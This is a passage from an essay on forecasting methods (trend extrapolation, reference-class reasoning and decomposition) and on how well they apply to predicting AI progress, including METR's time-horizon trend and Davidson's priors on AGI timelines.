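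Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly improved over the available data, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They report that their basic results don't depend on which data they include. But they selected the technologies using the whole of each series, and a forecaster partway through a series doesn't know whether the technology will end up among the 53 kept or the 13 dropped. The hindcasts therefore apply best to someone who already has good reason to expect continued improvement.

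Fast-improving technologies were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, s was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a technology improving by 20% a year was about five times as noisy as one improving by 2%. Experience curves, a common alternative to time trends, relate cost to the number of units firms have produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right.

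### Technology forecasts graded afterwards

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded published technology forecasts made with any method. Only two of the nine attributes it examined, the method and how far ahead the forecast looked, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened. Experts therefore seemed best at judging whether something would happen, while quantitative methods seemed best for predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

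Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of how far ahead it looked, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this standard, about 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

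Kott and Perconti's own results look much better. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works published in or around the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them rating each one. The average rating was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects.

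The gap between 14% and 76% comes at least partly from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave full credit to any technology that existed by 2020, even if it had arrived in 2005, while Fye and colleagues penalised early arrivals as well as late ones. The 1990s forecasts also relied on judgement and rarely on fitted trends, and Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that the forecasts left out. Their result is therefore weak evidence for extrapolation, and an AI forecaster who names a year should be scored by Fye and colleagues' stricter standard.

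Some evidence links forecast accuracy to trends. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel judge one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel rated fewer than half of all the predictions as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Kott and Perconti cite Albright's explanation that steady gains in computing power and falling costs were already visible in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, although their data didn't show why.

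### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do, whereas trends in computing hardware describe what goes into AI. METR's researchers time skilled professionals on software tasks, have an AI system attempt each task several times, and fit a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the success rate on the curve is 50%.

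Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, from picking out the right file in a few seconds to projects that take many hours. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). For models from 2024 alone, it doubled every 143 days.

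Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that this interval left out most of their uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about how well the tasks represent real work.

The next year provided a test. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes excluding tasks whose text is public. The table shows what different rules would have forecast from the 60-minute starting point and how many doublings too low each forecast was.

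| Rule | Forecast for February 2026 | Short of 12.0 hours (all tasks) | Short of 7.2 hours (private tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 hour | 3.6 doublings | 2.8 doublings |
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.2 hours | 1.9 doublings | 1.2 doublings |
| Doubling every 143 days | 5.4 hours | 1.2 doublings | 0.4 doublings |

Both trends were much more accurate than a forecast of no change. But the slower trend, which was based on far more data, gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of almost four. Even at 166 days, the fast end of the trend's 95% interval, the forecast would have been only 4.2 hours.

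Some of the miss could come from a change in measurement. In January 2026, between the two releases, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models hadn't changed. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. This resembles the earlier invented example of a series that speeds up when the testers change the tasks, except that METR announced the change and published both sets of figures. The change also barely affected the starting point, since the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only from 56 to 60 minutes.

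In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure already includes this correction. Other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Correcting errors in the human times might lower them by a further 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. None of the central adjustments alone would lower Opus 4.6's horizon even to the faster trend's forecast of 5.4 hours. If the private-task figure and the 30% reduction both applied in full, the horizon would be about 5 hours. Measurement error might therefore explain most of the gap between the measured horizon and the faster trend's forecast, but it can't easily explain the gap for the slower trend.

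### Slow trend or fast trend

In early 2025, evidence from extrapolation in other fields favoured the slower trend for METR's series. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts had shown that longer fitting windows work better, and the forecasting competitions had favoured damping, which would have lowered the forecast further. Both recommendations would have made the forecast less accurate. One year of one series can't overturn thousands of hindcasts, but the result suggests that the fine details of a method may not carry over to a new field even if the method itself does.

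There were signs of acceleration at the time. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but they put little confidence in the faster trend because they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. A forecaster who had chosen the faster trend would have been closer to the truth, but if she had chosen it because she already expected rapid progress, her accuracy would have been partly luck.

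In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time still depends heavily on which years the trend is fitted to. With the new suite, it is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Going from 12 hours to a month-long horizon of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, so starting from February 2026, the three rates give dates of February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027. All three are well before the mid-2029 estimate that Kwa and colleagues had published less than a year earlier.

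A forecaster could also have kept the slower trend and widened her error bars. Doubling every 207 days is a rise of 1.22 a year in natural logarithms. If METR's series were as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's relationship suggests for a technology improving at that rate, s would be about 0.95. With six years of data, the typical error one year ahead would be a factor of about 3.7. The forecast for February 2026 would have run from about 50 minutes to 12 hours, with the measured value at the upper edge, so the miss would have been unremarkable. For the month-long horizon, the typical error would have been about 3.4 years either way, much wider than the interval Kwa and colleagues calculated from their data.

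This calculation takes its noise level from technology costs, most of which changed far more slowly than time horizons do. METR's early series was less noisy, so estimating s from it would have given a narrower range. But a change in rate is hard to foresee from a short, smooth series, which is a good reason to take error bars from a larger set of technologies.

### Running out of tasks

METR's time-horizon measurements barely work for the strongest AI systems. The last update logged on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is dated 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical reanalysis from October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), also treats May as the end of the series.

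Time-horizon estimates for frontier models depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that frontier models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest. The 40% difference between the two figures for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research tasks that it did especially well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the difference only showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

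Near the top of the range, the choice of curve can give a better model a shorter time horizon. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its 50% point further out.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the horizon represents the same amount of progress. The standard method assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They instead estimated the shape of that relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and their model predicted success on held-out tasks better than the baseline. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.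 Some of the early growth in horizons may therefore have required little improvement in ability. This can't explain the acceleration after February 2025, though, because the growth from 1 hour to 12 was all beyond the range where difficulty hardly rose. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Task saturation also makes the forecast harder to score. No task in METR's suite takes a person longer than 30 hours, so the suite couldn't measure a month-long horizon if an AI system reached one in 2027 or 2029. Researchers would need a new suite, and they would have to decide whether its measurements and the old trend describe the same quantity. The forecast may end up as hard to resolve as "AGI by 2027", even though it seemed to have a clear test.

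### From a trend to an event

Extrapolation's track record comes from forecasting measured quantities. People who cite METR's trend usually care about events, such as AI replacing software teams or doing research by itself. Predicting those events from the trend takes further assumptions, which the competitions and hindcasts did not test. In January, a main contributor to the original study complained in a piece for METR (2026) that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. For example, the time horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work alone.

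The 50% success rate is the easiest assumption to quantify. METR notes that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer might want 80% success, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a difference of two to two and a half doublings. That postpones the predicted date by 14 to 18 months if horizons double every 207 days, and by six to eight months if they double every 89 days.

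The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and unrealistic, and criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues themselves found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved on them at a similar rate. So messiness may delay the event by a roughly fixed number of doublings without slowing the trend. This would support the method if the pattern held on jobs much messier than any METR tested, but nobody has shown that it does.

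Careful studies extrapolate the trend without using it to predict events. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of AI coding agents, fits trend lines starting in 2019 and 2023, excluding models with horizons above 16 hours, and projects when horizons will reach a working day, week, month and year. It also fits a line to earlier models only and compares its predictions with the results of later models. The study describes its projected dates as an extrapolation that holds only if the trend continues, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products. It adds that checking the predictions against later benchmark results can't show when customers will leave their software vendors.

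Whether a task counts as "a month of work" depends on who does it. METR's times come mostly from people new to the task, such as contractors. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held for longer jobs, a task that takes a contractor 167 hours, or about a month, would take a maintainer about 9 to 33 hours.

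## Reference-class reasoning

Trend extrapolation needs a quantity measured many times. The arrival of human-level AI would be a single event, so a forecaster has no earlier values to extend. She can still base a starting estimate on how similar undertakings have turned out.

### From past cases to a forecast

Suppose a city's engineers estimate that a new railway will cost £500 million. A forecaster collects forty finished railways and compares each one's final cost with its original estimate. Half of them overran by more than 30%, and a fifth overran by more than 60%. Without yet looking at the plans for the new railway, she advises the city to set aside £650 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £800 million for an 80% chance.

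She can then adjust for what she knows about it. In *Delusions of Success* (2003), Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman give a formula:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between estimates of this kind and actual outcomes. Suppose the average overrun in the reference class is 30%, but the engineers have surveyed the ground and expect 10%. If r is 0.2, the forecast is 30 + 0.2 × (10 − 30), or 26%. The forecaster would accept the engineers' figure if r were 1 and ignore it if r were 0. She needs past estimates and their outcomes to calculate r, and if she adjusts by feel instead, she is guessing its value.

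Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed reference-class reasoning in the late 1970s because people tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. They blamed the "inside view", which is forecasting from the details of one's own plan. The "outside view" starts from the results of similar projects. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes a team he assembled to write a school textbook. Its members estimated that they needed between a year and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how comparable teams had done. The expert, who had just given a low estimate himself, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. The story shows that a person can know the relevant cases and still not use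 them, but one story can't show how often the outside view does better.

Choosing the class involves a trade-off between similarity and sample size. If the new railway runs through tunnels, the forecaster might keep only the five tunnelled railways among her forty. These five resemble the new one more closely, but a single unusual project now makes up a fifth of her evidence.

### Budgets for public works

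The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for public works. *From Nobel Prize to project management* presents the procedure's first practical use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. By then the British Treasury had found that large public projects cost on average 38% more than estimated. In 2003 it made reference-class forecasting compulsory for its own projects above £40 million and for transport projects above £5 million.

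*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined the results in 107 major projects in Britain and the United States. The average British overrun fell from 38% before the rule to 5% afterwards. Britain also beat its target for the share of projects finished within budget by 12%, while the United States, which had not adopted the method, missed the target by 17%.

Overruns could have fallen without British planners getting better at telling which projects would be expensive. Suppose a project estimated at £100 million costs £138 million. If the Treasury adds 31% to the estimate, the budget becomes £131 million and the project overruns by only 5%. The method corrects an error that most estimates share, and it can do so only because someone has measured that error on finished projects.

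The comparison over time is also rough. The government had discarded its records of the earlier projects, so Park compared 39 recent ones with the Treasury's published average. The Treasury's review covered large public procurement in general, whereas the recent projects were in transport. Larger budgets may also raise costs, since managers are more likely to spend money they already have. Part of the forecast's accuracy would then come from its effect on spending. Planners who expect the Treasury to increase their estimates might also submit lower ones.

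Hindcasts avoid the problem of managers spending money because it is in the budget, since the researcher calculates the budget after the project has ended. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference-class forecasting with the usual alternatives on data from real projects. These included Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates the project many times with randomly drawn costs and durations, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from the work done and money spent so far. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

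*Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a review for the British government, suggests one reason for this result. Monte Carlo simulation uses historical data, but the project manager still has to make assumptions about how costs vary, and those assumptions can be too optimistic. The version of reference-class forecasting in these tests leaves much less to the user's judgment than the formula with r does. Its good results are therefore only weak evidence that forecasters who find a base rate and then move far from it will do well.

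Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about how much the method could do against deliberate understatement. Local governments sometimes submit low estimates because they know honest ones would lose them the funding. Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where this was the main cause of overruns. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should help there too, provided an independent agency did the checking. The British results fit his view, although they don't separate the two causes. AI forecasters may also have reasons to prefer one answer, and Kahneman's condition is harder to meet when they choose their own reference classes.

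In transport, researchers can also test whether a case belongs in the class. When the Department for Transport commissioned reference classes in 2004, the researchers included American projects, which followed regulations and building practices similar to Britain's, but left out Asian projects, which did not. Tests then found no significant difference between British and American overruns. The researchers could run these tests because they had outcomes from both countries.

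### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tried the method on a much wider range of questions in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments in which the team randomly assigned forecasters to a training module of less than an hour or to no training. The module covered how to use comparison classes, another name for reference classes, as well as averaging, statistical models and common biases.

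Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones in every year. Chang and colleagues used the original form of the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions is twice the version defined earlier, so always answering 50% scores 0.5.

| Year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
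| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These experiments are good evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence that comparison classes were the reason. In the first year, a third group learned to challenge assumptions, look for key causes and imagine the best and worst outcomes, but not to use comparison classes. They improved by 11%, about the same as the group that learned to use them. The analysis also counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. In the first year, 152 untrained forecasters did so, compared with 119 and 113 in the trained groups. If more of the trained people dropped out, those who stayed may have been unusually keen.

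In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles from their training they had used. They ticked "comparison classes" for 580 of 6,714 explanations. The matching forecasts had an average error score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for trained forecasters who ticked no box and 0.49 for the untrained group. "Comparison classes" had the strongest link to accuracy of the ten principles.

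But which boxes forecasters ticked depended on circumstances as well as methods. Those who ticked "post-mortem analysis" had by far the worst score, 1.04, and Chang and colleagues explain that people normally conduct a post-mortem after a forecast has gone badly. Similarly, people may have ticked "comparison classes" when a good base rate was easy to find, or better forecasters may have used comparison classes more often.

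A team that also included Mellers and Tetlock later called this evidence "far from decisive" because it relied on what forecasters said they had done. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) instead looked for comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One question from 2019 asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. A forecaster taking the inside view wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

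Karvetski and colleagues trained a program on 200 explanations of forecasts, half of which used a comparison class, to estimate the probability that any other explanation used one. Among 485 paid online workers, the correlation between a forecaster's average on this measure and their accuracy was 0.18. In data from the Good Judgment Project, covering 1,948 yearly records of forecasters, it was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the text. The measure therefore accounted for about 3% of the variance in accuracy in the first dataset and 10% in the second.

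In the tournament's fourth year, the program's measure predicted accuracy better than forecasters' own reports did (0.33 against 0.15). The two measures correlated at only 0.29, so a forecaster's claim to have used a comparison class does not reliably show that their explanation contains one. The words that most influenced the program included "year", "last", "average" and "highest". Someone extending a trend would use the same words, so the program may have rewarded attention to past data in general.

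The 2019 tournament had 399 questions, which stayed open for an average of 97 days. Of these, 279 were about politics and international relations and only 15 were about technology, including one about a merger of telecommunications firms. Even if comparison classes caused all the gains in accuracy, the evidence would mainly apply to forecasts of political events a few months ahead.

### Four reference classes for AGI

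The best-known application of the method to AGI is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), which Tom Davidson wrote as a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson asks what someone should have believed about AGI in 2021 if they had known only how long researchers had been trying to build it, how much effort and computing power they had used, and that nobody had succeeded. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

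Davidson begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Laplace's version assumes at the start that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/(n + 2). AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, and the rule gave a chance of 1/66 for the following year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036.

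But the same rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/N, where a larger N means a harder problem. After n failures, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + n), so the chance of another failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). For the year after that, it is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). Multiplying these fractions over m years cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves:

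chance of success within m years = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 failures and 16 more years, this is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4.2%. With 1/100 it is about 8.9%, and with 1/1,000 it is about 1.5%. (The formula uses Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Halving that setting changes the 4.2% only to 3.6%.)

Davidson used four reference classes to estimate the first-year chance, which the formula takes as an input. The table converts his figures for each class into a chance of AGI by 2036.

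| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build: optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same class: conservative reading | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same class: lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |
| Important technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
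| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Even within the class that Davidson considers most relevant, the estimate varies by a factor of about 24. He lists eleven past successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes can't be used to estimate how often such efforts fail, and he tries to allow for this in the conservative reading. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant. The class of transformative technologies has perhaps two members, or none if the impact has to match that of AGI.

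Davidson calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and says he chose the classes because he could derive numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. Reviewers suggested other classes.

The 64 years of failure make little difference, although they are the firmest fact in the calculation. With a first-year chance of 1/300, they lower the chance of success within 16 years from 5.1% to 4.2%. They would matter much more to someone who started with Laplace's 50% than to someone who already expected AGI to take centuries. Within Davidson's range, the answer depends mostly on the choice of reference class.

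Two other choices need judgement. He considers starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, which raises the 8.9% to 12%. He also tries counting growth in research effort or computing power instead of years. Because he expected both to grow quickly, these versions give central estimates of 8% for research effort and 15% for computing power. He weights all the versions by intuition to reach an overall estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

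The model deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. Assuming that nothing so far counts as AGI, there will have been 70 failed years by the end of 2026, with 10 years remaining until 2036. The formula then gives 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%, despite six years of rapid progress. Davidson intended his figure as a starting point for people to revise using such evidence. But forecasters have to judge for themselves how much to revise it, and their revision may matter more than the starting point.

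Davidson's second class is a check on the whole approach. Researchers in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and he put the expected number arriving within a decade below 0.5. If his formula predicted many more, the first-year chance would be too high. This is a sensible test of consistency, but it compares the results with Davidson's own expectations, whereas the British Treasury compared estimates with what projects had cost.

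### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reference-class reasoning fails completely for human extinction caused by AI, because nothing like it has happened. They place forecasts on a spectrum. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer. The choice of class is vaguer for geopolitical events, and AI extinction is much further along the spectrum. People have proposed classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

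Tetlock defends the method, in a passage Chang and colleagues quote, by arguing that events that look unique usually belong to several classes. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone, so a Greek exit seemed to have no precedent. A forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Tetlock says the same of the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Chang and colleagues make a similar point with their results, in which using comparison classes was associated with better accuracy on questions that some sceptics considered unique.

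Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even these political events are far less unusual than AI extinction, but they concede that the difference is one of degree and that no forecast has a single correct reference class. Their phrase "no reference class" is therefore too strong. Anyone can put AI extinction in a class, but the choice of class matters. The superforecasters' critics compare advanced AI to a smarter species instead of an ordinary technology, and the two classes lead to very different forecasts.

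A 50-year-old man's chance of living to 80 is one figure for men in general, another for smokers and another for smokers who run marathons, and he may belong to all three groups. Philosophers often treated this as a problem only for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class. The philosopher Alan Hájek, one of the reviewers of Davidson's report, argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the other main accounts of probability face versions of it. If probability is a share of equally possible cases, it depends on how one divides up the cases. If it is a physical tendency, it depends on which features of the set-up one specifies. People who treat probability as a personal degree of belief, and ask only that beliefs fit together, avoid the problem but get no advice about what to believe. Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities,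 such as the chance of reaching 80 given that the man smokes, are the basic kind.

If Hájek is right, critics can't dismiss a forecast about AI merely because its probability depends on the choice of reference class, since the same is true of insurance premiums. But forecasts that depend on this choice can still differ in quality. Insurers' answers vary by perhaps 20% across reasonable classes, while Davidson's vary by a factor of 24 within one class. Insurers also find out whether they chose well, because accidents keep happening. A tournament forecaster who compares Greece with the wrong cases gets a bad score within months and can choose differently next time. Nobody can learn this way which class is best for forecasting AI extinction.

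Forecasters can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk that an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. A similar estimate for AI would require a stable relationship between small failures and large ones, and a way to calculate which failures would be fatal. Progress in technology and government is much less regular than the physics of impacts.

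Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion covers public policy, not private decisions or academic forecasting. They think governments must justify burdensome restrictions to people who disagree, and that an estimate which depends on a contestable reference class can't provide this justification. One reader objected that without a good reference class, a confident low estimate has no better support than a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This answer is about who should have to justify a policy, and it gives no reason to think the probability is low.

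### What people mean by the outside view

Many writers on AI appeal to "the outside view", a phrase that suggests the evidence from infrastructure and tournaments supports their arguments. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that members of the effective altruism community, who write a lot about AI forecasts, had stretched the phrase to cover many procedures, including reasoning from a single analogy, extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several approaches, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting conclusions that sound strange. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the procedure.

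This is good advice for judging a method by its record. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts support trend extrapolation, and the tests of project budgets support reference classes, but neither tests whether to distrust strange conclusions. If all three are called the "outside view", a forecaster can borrow the credibility of one for another. The distinction between a plan's details and the results of similar plans is still clear, and it can remain useful even when people misuse the term. Davidson also calls his approach an outside view, but he spells out his classes, formula and weights, so readers can see which parts resemble the tested procedure.

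*Taboo "Outside View"* opens with someone's claim that people must use the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI's abilities, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. The absence of past cases makes every method less reliable, including the outside view.

### Agreed classes and plentiful cases

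Reference-class reasoning has been validated only for groups of projects or political events where people broadly agree on which cases are similar and enough cases have finished to show how outcomes vary. The evidence on project budgets concerns the method directly, while the evidence on political questions consists of a successful training course that included the method and a modest correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy.

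In the argument from tested methods, this evidence supports premise 2, that the method has proved reliable where people have tested it. The choice of class is an input, so premise 5 requires separate evidence that the class is suitable. A railway forecaster can cite the records of other railways, but an AGI forecaster has at best a short list of past inventions and her own sense of how closely they resemble AGI. Her forecast is more credible if she names several classes before calculating and publishes the whole range of answers, though in Davidson's case that range would be wide, from less than 1% to 12%.

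Some questions that bear on AI meet the conditions for reference-class reasoning. A forecast of AI progress may assume that a company will finish a large data centre by a certain date, and forecasters can compare the company's schedule with those of many completed construction projects. They would have good reason to trust the date they estimate this way, or at least to prefer it to the company's own. They would still need another way to estimate what an AI system trained in that data centre could do.

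## Decomposition

Decomposition means splitting a question into parts. It is one way to estimate what an AI system trained in a new data centre will be able to do. People decompose both quantities and events, but researchers have tested the method much more thoroughly on quantities.

### Quantities and events

Suppose a city wants to know how much paint its road crews will use next year. The city has 2,000 kilometres of marked road, the crews repaint a quarter of it each year, and each kilometre takes 40 litres, so the answer is 20,000 litres. The forecaster can look up the length of road and ask a foreman about the rest.

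An event can be split into the steps that lead to it. The probability that all the steps happen is a product too:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the council has a 60% chance of approving a tram line, the government then has a 50% chance of paying for it, and the builders then have a 70% chance of finishing by 2032, the line has a 21% chance of opening on time.

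The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but anyone can check the paint figure by measuring a few kilometres of road. The 50% has no such check, because the government will either pay or not, and neither outcome would prove the forecaster wrong.

Forecasters can also split a question into alternative conditions, estimate the quantity under each one, and average the estimates, weighted by the probability of each condition. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines this approach. A hospital could forecast winter admissions this way, with one estimate for a mild winter and another for a severe one.

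### Postcards, shoes and wheat

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa called "divide and conquer" the spirit of decision analysis, but there was little evidence that it worked. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested it on 151 students at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Half of each class, chosen at random, answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other half estimated the parts, including the population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes, how many cigarettes each smoker smoked and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco made.

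The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both have a ratio of 5. They repeated the experiment with three groups of students. Across the 13 resulting comparisons, decomposition had the lower median error in 11, tied in one and was slightly worse in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

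Decomposition helped most with the questions the students knew least about. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which were already close. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent in for a radio contest (66.5 million). In one group, the median direct answer was wrong by a factor of 831 and the median decomposed answer by a factor of 148, which is a large improvement but still too inaccurate to be useful.

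The researchers chose the parts, whereas an AI forecaster usually chooses her own. In a small side test, eleven students who devised their own parts did worse on both questions than eleven who were given them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied when the method works. They expected it to help with quantities that were both very large and uncertain, because people have little feeling for such numbers. They recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and asked ten questions, again assigning people at random to answer directly or in parts. The table gives the average error ratios (geometric means).

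| Question | Correct answer | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
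| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
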